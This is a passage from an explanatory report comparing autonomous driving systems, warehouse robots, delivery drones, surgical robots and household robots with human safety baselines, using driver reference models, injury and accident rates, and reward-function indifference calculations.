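UN Regulation 157 sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping on motorways and offers two reference models as guidance. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, their purpose is to separate preventable traffic scenarios from unpreventable ones. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024), the simpler one, the "competent and careful" model, handles a vehicle cutting in from the next lane as follows:

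1. The other vehicle can wander up to 0.375 metres either side of its lane centre without causing a reaction. Once it goes further, the clock starts.
2. The driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
3. The driver then brakes if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
4. Deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there. The model never steers.

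Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a vehicle edges out of a stationary queue into its lane. Treating that vehicle as standing still gives these stopping distances:

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 5.6 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 10.4 m |
| Deceleration building up | 0.6 s | 7.9 m |
| Full braking | 1.5 s | 8.9 m |
| Total | 3.3 s | about 33 m |

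The crash counts as preventable if the vehicle was 33 metres away when timing began, but as unpreventable if it was 25 metres away, because the modelled driver would still hit it at 39 km/h. A driving system with the same brakes and a half-second reaction time would stop in 24 metres and avoid that crash, but the comparison doesn't require it to.

A stricter test would use the limits of physics. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a hazard test for learned driving policies, counts a collision as unavoidable only if constant braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented it. The test allows no reaction time, so the car in the example could stop in 12 metres. For gaps between 12 and 33 metres, a crash would count as the machine's failure under this test but not under the human-driver model.

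### How the Regulation 157 models compare with real drivers

The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both vehicles and brakes in proportion to the threat. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when a situation is becoming unsafe and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 cut-in near-crashes from SHRP 2. They removed each driver's evasive braking from the recording, kept the car at constant speed and let a model take over. When neither a driver nor a model reacted, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

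| | Competent and careful model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, out of 24 | 21 (88%) | 24 (100%) |
| Median start of braking, compared with the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The real drivers had avoided all 24. The three crashes of the competent and careful model involved vehicles that moved sideways quickly, because the model starts to brake only after a fixed delay. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the vehicle is 1.8 metres wide, a vehicle drifting over at 0.5 metres per second is 10 centimetres into the car's lane when the model starts to brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres in.

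The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) found a similar difference in experiments on open roads, where drivers often braked less than this model would have when another car moved in ahead of them. They briefly accepted a short gap and let it widen gradually.

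The real drivers have a perfect record partly because the sample contains only near-crashes. This selection probably matters little, because only 3 of the 685 cut-ins from which the sample came were crashes. Olleja and colleagues also left out events where the driver steered away or where distraction contributed. They still think their drivers, two thirds of them under 35, were closer to average or worse than to competent and careful. If so, a model that brakes later than these drivers did is a poor standard. The test covers only cut-ins, but the regulation also applies the models to vehicles ahead that brake or that change lane and reveal an obstacle.

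A model that reacts too late lets a system pass even if the system has crashes that ordinary people avoid. A model that reacts too early can fail a system for a crash that no person would have prevented, for example when a vehicle drifts slightly within its lane and swerves across two seconds later.

### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Any fixed delay also needs a starting point, and traffic often doesn't provide a clear one. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes an alternative that starts the clock at the first surprising evidence of a conflict. Waymo uses this idea in its NIEON model, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The response time depends on how quickly the evidence builds up:

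response time = a + b × (time from the first surprising sign to the end of the build-up)

Waymo fits a and b to recordings of drivers who were looking at the road. For example, if both were 0.5 (an invented value), the response time would be 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian who steps out within 0.2 seconds, and 1.5 seconds for a hazard that takes 2 seconds to develop.

The model then brakes, reaching 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds. The simulation also includes braking while swerving left and while swerving right, and keeps the best of the three results. A real driver has to pick one, so this makes the standard stricter. With the same 1.15-second delay as the Regulation 157 model, NIEON would stop the car in the example in 29.5 metres instead of 33. Each tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres, so the delay affects the stopping distance at least as much as the braking does.

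Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the model with Waymo's software. They started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Reconstructions and exclusions left 72 crashes, in which they could put the simulated Waymo car in the place of 91 road users. In 52 of these cases the original driver had started the conflict, and the Waymo car avoided every crash by not making the same mistake. In the other 39 it had to respond to somebody else's mistake. Three of these were collisions from behind that it could not prevent, and it avoided 20 without any urgent manoeuvre. That left 16 emergencies in which to compare it with NIEON:

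| | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes could easily be chance. The injury risks are more informative. Waymo's car had a lower injury risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed, mainly because it responded earlier. All six involved someone turning left across its path. But Waymo built the software, the simulator and the reference model, and the results are old, since the version published in April 2026 reports the same 16 conflicts as the one Waymo released in 2022.

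NIEON also starts each conflict at the Waymo car's speed and position, so the comparison covers only the emergency response, a restriction that Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. In one case, the model had a higher injury risk than the original driver, who had been travelling just below the speed limit while the Waymo car drove at the limit. If a system approaches a blind junction too fast, the model starts at the same speed. Both may then crash, and the comparison does not count the crash against the system, much as NAVSIM's filter does not penalise a planner when the human also failed.

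### Auditing a policy scenario by scenario

Waymo uses NIEON to decide whether new software is ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios that Waymo ran before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The scenarios fall into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In each group, the software must have no more collisions than NIEON and no more events with a high risk of serious injury. NIEON's response time is stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's software passed, but the paper gives no collision counts by group, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

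Grouping scenarios prevents good results with cars from hiding bad ones with pedestrians, but it can't reveal problems in situations that nobody thought to include. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken control on the road. A quarter matched no scenario in the collection, and Waymo added scenarios to cover them.

The inherited behaviour can also make a change between versions look smaller. One release braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians than the previous one, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions in that group. Relative to NIEON, however, the difference was only one collision, because the car's new behaviour also changed the time at which the model began to react. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it.

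A scenario test is most useful for finding a particular fault. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware three times in each of 99 cases where another vehicle turned across its path. It crashed in every run of 55 cases and in no run of the other 44. It avoided a crash only when it was already slowing down as the other vehicle began to turn. When it crashed, its median reaction time was 2.1 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds in the simpler Regulation 157 model. An engineer can replay the 55 crash cases after every change to the software.

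None of this gives a crash rate, because Kusano and colleagues don't weight their scenarios by how often they occur, and they compare only what happens after a conflict has begun. Suppose people get into 10 conflicts per million miles and crash in 20 percent of them, while a driving system gets into 30 and crashes in 10 percent. The system handles each conflict better, but it crashes 3 times per million miles, compared with 2 for people.

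A good emergency response is even weaker evidence of how much risk the objective accepts, because emergency braking incurs only a small penalty. The Tartu reward function discussed earlier deducts 2.39 points for hitting a vehicle at 50 km/h and about 0.25 points for a five-second delay, so braking clearly scores higher when a crash is otherwise certain. A policy that maximises this function could therefore match NIEON in every emergency, even though the function's indifference point is very lenient.

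The leniency shows up earlier, in decisions that have a small downside on every trip and prevent a crash on very few. Suppose slowing down for a junction hidden by parked vans takes two seconds. That loses 0.1 points in the Tartu function, so counting only the collision penalty, slowing down is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of a crash by more than about 1 in 24. A careful driver would slow down for a far smaller risk. To test this, an auditor would need a reference model for the approach as well as the emergency. Scanlon and colleagues suggest developing one.

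### Which human to use

In 2022, the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland considered three standards for automated vehicles: safer than the average driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and as safe as a competent and careful driver. The people they consulted all wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest.

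The best argument for using the average driver as the standard is that any improvement on the average saves lives. Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Kalra and Groves, which found that releasing a slightly better system early does more good overall than waiting for a much better one. The average is also the only one of these standards that comes directly from crash records. However, it includes drunk and distracted drivers, and RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences.

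A model of a sober, always attentive driver sets a higher standard and is easy to apply consistently in simulation. It can serve as a target for a machine that never looks away from the road, even though every human driver sometimes does. The greater difficulty is that someone has to choose the model's response time, and Waymo does this itself.

The careful and competent driver has the advantage of already being a legal standard. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes it as the benchmark for judging human drivers in Britain. The standard also covers foresight and obeying the law, which NIEON leaves out. Its weakness is that it lacks a clear definition, as Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues note in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, a driver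 good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen this third standard, but as of December 2026 much of the law is unfinished:

| Jurisdiction | Position |
|---|---|
| UN | Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping. A broader regulation on automated driving awaits final adoption. |
| EU | Cars with automated lane keeping must meet Regulation 157. Fully automated vehicles have separate EU rules. |
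| Great Britain | A 2024 act requires safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers. The detailed principles are still a draft. |

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the broader regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The regulation requires driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which it treats as a general concept. A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers apply the concept through reference models, lists of good behaviours or a combination, provided they explain their method.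 This avoids forcing every manufacturer to use one flawed model, but two manufacturers could meet the same standard with very different reaction times.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the British principles, proposes a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers rather than a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence found this too low given what the machines can do. Others feared that a higher standard would delay the vehicles, or make them so cautious that people around them would drive more aggressively. The government also notes that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way. It rejected a numerical crash target because small early fleets can't produce enough data, and because crash records become available only after a vehicle has been allowed on the road. The consultation closed on 9 September, and BIBA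 (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

The British act also requires that automated vehicles make the roads safer overall. Using both standards seems sensible because population crash rates can show whether a fleet does more good than harm, and a model of a competent driver can help decide whether a particular crash was acceptable.

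### Driving safely and driving like a person

A reference model sets a minimum level of performance, but researchers also measure how closely a machine resembles human drivers, and a safer system can score worse on that measure. In the stopping example with a gap of 33 metres, the simpler Regulation 157 model starts to brake after 1.15 seconds and just avoids the crash. A system that starts after 1.25 seconds hits the other vehicle at 15 km/h, while one that starts after 0.3 seconds stops 12 metres short. The system that crashes would still be rated more humanlike on braking time, because it differs from the model by 0.1 seconds and the safer system differs by 0.85 seconds.

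A policy that copies human drivers can also copy their bad habits. In *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, human drivers changed lanes with less room than the critical distance specified in UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. A policy that reproduced their lane changes perfectly would also leave less than that distance.

Still, driving like a human has some value for safety, because other road users have to anticipate what a car will do. The British draft includes a principle that automated vehicles should behave predictably. Olleja and colleagues go further, arguing that a system should in general brake neither later nor earlier than a well-validated reference model. The limit on late braking is easy to defend, but early braking is a fault only if it surprises the driver behind or holds up traffic for no reason. An auditor can measure those effects directly instead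 of penalising every difference from human driving.

Comfort is another reason to study human driving. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises existing reference models for covering safety but not ride quality, and proposes a model learned from a large set of human driving data to cover both. Such a model could show whether a car accelerates or follows other traffic in a way passengers find normal. Using it to judge safety is riskier because ordinary driving contains few emergencies to learn from. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) recommends judging competence by performance in critical situations, and notes that a less skilled driver may be an unsatisfactory reference even in those situations.

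## Human baselines for aircraft, surgery, warehouses and homes

Knox and colleagues describe the indifference test as a method for many tasks besides driving. In their video-game example, the safe default is to finish a level immediately, and the gamble is to keep playing for more points and risk running out of time.

Checking the answer against people requires four things: a harmful event with a fixed definition, a unit of exposure, a record of people doing comparable work, and a default action whose outcome is known. Driving has usable versions of all four. Other fields have gaps:

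| Machine | Harmful event | Exposure | Human record | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Recordable injury | Hours worked | Good for injuries workers suffer, poor for injuries they cause | Stop, which is usually safe |
| Drone | Accident | Flight hours or flights | Good for people on board, thin for people on the ground | Stay on the ground, but only before take-off |
| Surgical robot | Complication | Operations | Large, but depends heavily on the patients | Don't operate, which can harm the patient |
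| Household robot | Breakage or minor injury | Hours or tasks | Almost none | Stop, which is usually safe |

### A warehouse robot, calculated in hours

US employers have to record work injuries that meet federal criteria. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives rates per 100 full-time workers, using this formula:

rate = (injuries / hours worked) × 200,000

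The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is the total for 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. In warehousing and storage, the rate was 4.4 in 2025, or about one injury per 45,000 hours.

The rewards in this example are invented. A mobile robot earns 1 point for each item it moves and loses 10,000 points if it injures someone. It moves 100 items an hour during an eight-hour shift, which ends after four hours if there is an injury.

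| | Robot finishes the shift | Robot injures someone halfway | Robot stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| Injury | 0 | −10,000 | 0 |
| Return | 800 | −9,600 | 0 |

The formula used for cars gives p = 9,600 / 10,400 = 0.923, or 12 completed shifts per injury. Adding the half shift before the injury gives 12.5 × 8 = 100 hours. Under this reward function, running the robot scores higher than not running it unless it injures someone more than once every 100 hours. That rate is about 450 times the rate at which the average warehouse worker gets hurt. Moving the indifference point to 45,000 hours would require a penalty of about 4.5 million points.

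The indifference point also depends on the robot's pace. If engineers double its speed without changing the rewards, it earns 200 points an hour and that point falls to 50 hours. The robot can then injure twice as many people per hour before parking scores better, even though the accepted injury rate per item hasn't changed.

Choosing which human rate to use is harder than the arithmetic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number and rate of nonfatal work injuries in detailed private industries* gives 2025 rates of 8.0 injuries per 100 full-time workers for couriers and 2.3 for manufacturing, or one injury per 25,000 and 87,000 hours. All these rates count injuries that workers suffer from any cause, including their own lifting and falls, whereas the relevant rate for a robot is how often it injures people. A closer human baseline would be how often forklift drivers hit colleagues per hour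 of driving, which these tables don't list separately. If every worker had one robot alongside, and each robot injured someone once every 45,000 hours, an existing rate of one injury per 45,000 hours worked would double.

A robot's running hours can also overstate people's exposure to it, because a robot behind a fence can run all night without putting anyone at risk. If people are within reach for a tenth of its running time, one injury per 45,000 running hours means one per 4,500 shared hours. US law also doesn't seem to forbid warehouse work above any particular injury rate, as it forbids driving above an alcohol limit, so an auditor has nothing to use as the lenient bound.

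Still, the calculation transfers most easily to warehouses. Stopping is usually safe for a robot on wheels, and its operator can log its hours exactly. Employers could collect the missing number, which is how many injuries people cause to others per hour of similar work.

### Injuries without contact

Robots can also change how often people get hurt without touching anyone. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes Greenwood, Burtch and Ravindran's study of Amazon warehouses. Warehouses with robots had 40 percent fewer severe injuries (those that made people miss work) than traditional ones, but 77 percent more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain. In online posts, workers at the robotic sites called the job less exhausting, but some reported having to pick items two to three times as fast.

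A reward function that penalises collisions would miss the extra strains, and so would an audit of the robot's contacts. An auditor would have to compare the injury records of whole buildings, and even then the unit of exposure matters. If the study's percentages are changes per hour worked, the change per item depends on how much faster people work:

| Injuries | Change per hour | Per item, at twice the pace | Per item, at three times the pace |
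|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | −40% | −70% | −80% |
| Non-severe | +77% | −12% | −41% |

The injury rate per hour better measures the risk to a worker. The rate per item is useful for comparing total injuries from shipping a fixed number of parcels, though the higher pace probably didn't apply to every job.

Other comparisons of Amazon's sites give conflicting results. Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023) cites the company's own figures for 2022, in which robotic sites had 15 percent fewer recordable injuries than other sites and 18 percent fewer injuries that led to time off work. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites the Strategic Organizing Center, a union-backed group, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54 percent more than at the others.

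Different definitions of a serious injury may explain part of the conflict. Suppose a traditional site has 2 severe and 3 non-severe injuries per 100 workers. Applying the changes from the George Mason study gives 1.2 and 5.3 at a robotic site, so the total rises by 30 percent while severe injuries fall. If the union-backed group counts cases that led to lighter duties as serious, its result could be compatible with the study's. Different definitions can't explain Amazon's figure, because recordable injuries include both kinds, but that figure comes from a later year. Robotic sites may also be newer or handle smaller goods, and a raw comparison would attribute the effects of those differences to the robots.

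### Flight hours, flights and people on the ground

Aviation has the best records of human accident rates outside driving. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates air accidents, defines an accident in its *Statistical Reviews* as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The event must happen between the time the first person boards to fly and the time everyone has left. Read literally, this definition excludes aircraft that nobody boards, so drones need a separate one.

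The closest crewed equivalent to most drone flying is probably general aviation, which covers US civil flying other than airline, commuter and air-taxi operations. The AOPA Air Safety Institute's *Overall Accident Data* lists 1,097 accidents in 28.4 million flight hours in 2023, or one per 26,000 hours. Of these, 186 were fatal, or 0.65 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* gives similar fatal accident rates of 0.71 for fiscal 2023 and an estimated 0.68 for fiscal 2024, and the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* gives 0.721 for calendar 2024. The choice of year matters more than the choice of source, since the FAA's rate was 0.95 in fiscal 2019.

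Aviation also has a published target. General Aviation News' *GA Fatal Accident Rate Down* (2026) gives it as 0.91 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for fiscal 2026, compared with an estimated actual rate of 0.44 up to early May. An auditor could use the target as a rough measure of tolerable risk, but the actual rate has been lower in most recent years.

The unit of exposure can change a comparison more than any of these choices. Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero* compares US airlines with scheduled commuter flights, using older data:

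| | Airlines | Commuter flights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.314 | 0.714 | 2.3 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 0.162 | 1.303 | 8.0 |

Dividing the rates shows that the average airline flight lasted 1.9 hours and the average commuter flight 33 minutes. If much of the risk comes from taking off and landing, short flights will have higher accident rates per hour. Delivery drones also fly short trips, so a rate per flight would be fairer for them. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives a worldwide airline rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights. But an airliner flies between surveyed runways with two pilots, so this rate is a poor baseline for a drone that lowers a parcel into a garden.

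People on board account for nearly all deaths in crewed aircraft accidents, including 316 of the 321 deaths in US civil aviation accidents in 2024. A delivery drone carries nobody, so the right baseline for it is how often crewed aircraft harm people who aren't on board. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, cites 25 general aviation accidents and incidents from 2013 to 2022 that harmed someone on the ground. At 28.5 million flight hours a year, that is about one per 11 million hours. This baseline still needs adjusting, because a light aircraft weighs far more than a delivery drone but spends less of its time low over houses.

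*Safety Facts*, from the drone company Zipline, reports more than 130 million autonomous miles without a serious injury, and compares this with over 600 crashes, nearly 100 injuries and at least one death in the same distance on US roads. The crash figure looks too high, since NHTSA's 2024 rate of one police-reported crash per 533,000 miles would give about 244. The larger problem is that most people hurt on the roads are inside vehicles, and Zipline's aircraft carry no people.

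Zipline's record is good, but it isn't yet enough to show that its drones are safer than light aircraft for people on the ground. At an assumed 60 mph, its 130 million miles took 2.2 million hours. At general aviation's rate of harm to people on the ground, one would expect about 0.2 cases in that time, so a fleet of light aircraft would most likely have had none either.

A road baseline makes sense for deciding whether drones should replace vans, but the comparison should be per delivery. Zipline has flown about 65 miles for each of its 2 million deliveries. A van that delivers many parcels on one round may drive far fewer miles per parcel.

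Several selection effects are specific to flying. Private pilots can wait for better weather, which lowers their accident rate, but the general aviation total also includes flight training and firefighting. Aircraft types may have more accidents in their early years, so it is fairer to compare a new drone fleet with crewed aircraft at a similar stage than with types that have flown for decades.

The default action is known only before take-off. The only harm from leaving a drone parked is that the customer doesn't get the parcel, so the indifference test works for the decision to launch. A drone in the air has no equivalent of stopping. A Zipline aircraft can return to its dock, and if it can't fix a fault it comes down by parachute. That is much safer than falling, but the aircraft still lands somewhere nobody chose. To test a decision made in flight, an auditor would need to use the risk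 of that landing as the default's score.

### Adjusting surgical complications for the patient

Surgery has extensive records of human performance, and gallbladder removal is a good test case because surgeons perform it so often. Its most feared complication is injury to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Surgeons can operate through small cuts with hand-held instruments (laparoscopy) or by controlling a robot's arms. The robots in these records do not act on their own, so the figures can be used to compare tools but not policies. They still show the difficulties that an autonomous system would face.

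The main difficulty is that a complication rate depends on who the patients are. In this invented example, the robot gets mostly easy cases:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Share of hard cases | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human surgeons | 2% | 10% | 50% | 6.0% |
| Robot | 3% | 12% | 10% | 3.9% |

The robot's overall rate is 35 percent lower, though it does worse with both kinds of patient. Risk adjustment corrects this by working out how many complications the human surgeons would have had with the robot's patients:

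expected rate = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

The robot's actual rate is 3.9 / 2.8 = 1.39 times the expected rate. Waymo's researchers use the same kind of weighting when they match human crash rates to the places where their cars drive. In practice, statisticians estimate a risk for each patient from age, other illnesses and similar records, and add up the risks.

Case selection can bias a comparison for or against the robot. *Implementation of a Robotic Surgical Program With the Dexter Robotic Surgery System* describes a hospital where surgeons used a new robot only for planned operations. They had no complications in 59 operations, which by the rule of three is compatible with a complication rate of up to 5 percent. At a US veterans' hospital described in *The robotic era*, unplanned operations rose from 17.8 percent of cases before the robot arrived to 41.7 percent once the surgeons used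 it for everyone, so a raw comparison there would make the robot look worse than it is.

Patients also differ between groups of surgeons. In the 150,509 operations covered by *Impact of surgeon caseload, case mix, and team composition on gender disparities*, patients of female surgeons had fewer complications, but they were also 1.3 years younger on average and less often male. Surgeons known for taking difficult cases may have high complication rates because colleagues send them those cases. A surgeon who turns down frail patients will have a low rate, which excludes the patients who never had an operation.

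Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, tested whether patient risk explains the known higher rate of bile duct injury when gallbladders are removed with a robot. Among 737,908 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65, these injuries were three times as common with robotic surgery as with laparoscopy, and the gap held across all levels of patient risk. Low-risk patients who had robotic surgery had more of these injuries than high-risk patients who had laparoscopy. Harder cases are therefore an unlikely explanation, although insurance records may lack details that a surgeon can see, such as inflammation and scarring.

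Surgeons' experience could still explain the gap between robotic and laparoscopic injury rates. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, cites a Medicare analysis that found major bile duct injuries in 0.72 percent of robotic operations and 0.23 percent of laparoscopic ones. It also cites studies of more than 4,000 robotic operations by experienced surgeons, with injury rates between 0 and 0.1 percent. Chance can't explain the difference between the robotic rates, since 4,000 operations would produce about 29 injuries at the Medicare rate and at most 4 at the lower rates. But hospitals with good results may be more willing to publish them. The human baseline for an autonomous surgical robot could differ by a factor of seven or more depending on whether the auditor includes all surgeons who use a robot or only the experienced ones.

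It is also unclear whether robots reduce complications in spine surgery. *Robot-assisted technique versus freehand technique for spine surgery* reviews eight meta-analyses of overall complications. Four found fewer complications with a robot, and four found no significant difference. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for seven of the eight.

### When refusing to operate does harm

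A parked car scores 0 because nothing happens to it. A patient whose surgeon declines to operate still has the disease, and the harm from leaving it untreated varies from patient to patient. Rearranging the indifference formula gives the highest complication rate at which operating is still worthwhile:

acceptable rate = (G(success) − G(refusing)) / (G(success) − G(complication))

In an invented example, a successful operation scores 0, a serious complication scores −100, leaving gallstones that rarely hurt scores −1, and leaving an infected gallbladder scores −30. With these scores, the highest acceptable complication rate is 1 percent for the patient with gallstones and 30 percent for the patient with the infection.

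Suppose a designer instead copies the usual driving reward and gives 1 for success, 0 for refusing and −99 for a complication. The acceptable complication rate is then 1 percent for every patient. If the infected patient has a 5 percent risk of a complication, the robot refuses to operate, although by the first set of scores operating loses 5 points on average and refusing loses 30. A surgical reward function that gives 0 for refusing can therefore be dangerous because it sets the acceptable complication rate too low, whereas published driving reward functions are dangerous because they set the acceptable crash rate too high.

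Often the alternative to the robot is a human surgeon. If that surgeon would have a complication in a fraction h of similar operations, refusing scores −100h, and the acceptable complication rate for the robot is also h. The human baseline is then the default, so nobody has to choose a limit between the rates of the teenager and the drunk driver. The calculation depends on adjusting h accurately for the particular patient's risk. The acceptable rate also varies by hospital, because where no surgeon is available, the alternative might be drugs, a drain or a long journey, each with its own risks.

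Stopping partway through an operation is worse than refusing to start, because the patient already has open wounds, so the practical default is for a person to take over. In the hospital with the new robot, surgeons finished two of the 59 operations with laparoscopy, one of them because a robotic arm had collided and the robot couldn't reach the inflamed gallbladder. A complication rate recorded with a surgeon ready to take over therefore reflects the performance of both the robot and the surgeon.

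### How far autonomous surgery is from a complication rate

Autonomous surgery remains largely confined to academic research, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026). *ArthroCut* (2026) cites the earlier Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, which stitched soft tissue in living animals more consistently than human surgeons did. Stitch consistency is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show how often surgery causes complications.

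In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a learned policy removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. A surgeon placed the instruments, told the policy which phase of the operation came next and could take back control at any time. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward joint position and a safety program stopped the robot before the policy could act. The success rate is 3 out of 4, or 3 out of 3 if that attempt is excluded. Even four flawless operations would be compatible with a complication rate of up to 53 percent. Showing that a robot injures the bile duct less often than the 0.23 percent reported for laparoscopy would take about 1,300 operations without such an injury.

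Researchers could learn more quickly from surgical errors that don't cause complications, which are the counterpart of near misses. For *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, reviewers watched videos of 106 gallbladder operations in Veracruz, Mexico, and found 705 errors in 3,180 steps, or nearly 7 per operation. Between 97 and 99 percent were procedural, mainly repeated or added steps, rather than mistakes in carrying out a step. A robot that never repeated a step would therefore have a far lower error count than the surgeons, even if it sometimes cut the wrong duct.

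Training tasks allow a cleaner comparison because every participant does the same task. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) compared 12 novices and 6 surgeons moving small rings between pegs manually, through a humanoid robot and through a standard surgical robot. Their average weighted error scores were 7.0 manually, 4.5 with the humanoid and 4.6 with the standard robot. People controlled both robots, so the scores don't measure a policy, but an autonomous system could do the same task and be scored in the same way. Patient selection wouldn't affect that comparison, but the task leaves out most of what makes operating on patients difficult.

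Surgery therefore has enough human data for a baseline but almost no machine data to compare with it. The designer can still use the indifference calculation now, as long as they score refusal separately for each kind of patient.

### Household robots and the missing record of small accidents

In homes, the human record is missing. Hospitals treat broken hips and bad burns, but nobody counts how often people drop plates or bump into children, or logs the hours they spend on housework.

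Injury rates from paid work are a partial substitute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 2025 rates of 4.0 injuries per 100 full-time workers in accommodation, which includes hotels, and 4.6 in nursing and residential care, or about one injury per 50,000 and 43,000 hours worked, respectively. Like the warehouse figures, these rates are flawed because they count harm to workers but not to guests or patients. Hotel rooms also differ from many homes in having fewer toys, pets and toddlers.

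Without human rates, designers use proxies. The safety score in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, the robot-arm study whose reward model needed an auditor, combines signs of abnormal contact, excessive movement and abrupt changes. The researchers set the scale from training data on robot movements, so a score of 0.8 shows how a movement compares with those of other robots, not whether a careful person would have done better. If most robots in the data bump into things, a bump may score as fairly normal.

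A laboratory could start to fill this gap without putting cameras in people's homes. It could ask people to load a dishwasher or clear a table in a test kitchen, measure their contacts and drops with the same sensors used for the robot, and score people and robot on the same scale. In the ring-transfer study, which collected similar data, participants dropped a ring 0.83 times on average when they worked manually and 1.11 times through the humanoid. The spread between people was larger than either average, so 18 participants are too few to show whether such a small difference is real. People may also be more careful in a laboratory than in their own kitchens, which would make the baseline too strict.

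Such tests could give a usable rate for drops and spills within months, but not for scalds or falls, which are too rare to appear in a test kitchen. Freezing is also not always a safe default. A robot that freezes while carrying laundry is merely in the way, but one that freezes while helping someone out of bed may cause them to fall.

### Harms that people rarely cause

Some machine failures have no human baseline because people rarely fail in the same way. NTSB Reports (2025) describes an Amazon delivery drone that hit the boom of a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from its base. The drone's planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane could reach 300 feet. Ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day, and their scan at 6:58 that morning had found none. Pilots also hit cranes, but a pilot flying in daylight has a chance of seeing a crane that arrived after the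 morning scan.

An auditor can still count crashes with unfamiliar causes when comparing a drone's total injury rate with the human rate, because the comparison covers injuries from all causes. A designer can also set a penalty for an injury without knowing how often people cause the same accident, since a broken leg is equally bad whether a forklift driver or a robot caused it.

This approach fails for harms so rare or so large that no fleet will have a record of them in time. Engineers then set an absolute limit. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) does this for a group of drones on a search-and-rescue mission. The table compares three of its limits with the closest human rates, using mid-air collision figures from *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025):

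| Event | Limit, per flight hour | Closest human rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| One drone crashes out of control | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 26,000 (any general aviation accident) |
| Several drones collide in the air or with terrain | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 4 million (general aviation), 1 in 640 million (jet transports) |
| Someone else takes control of the swarm | 1 in 1 billion | None |

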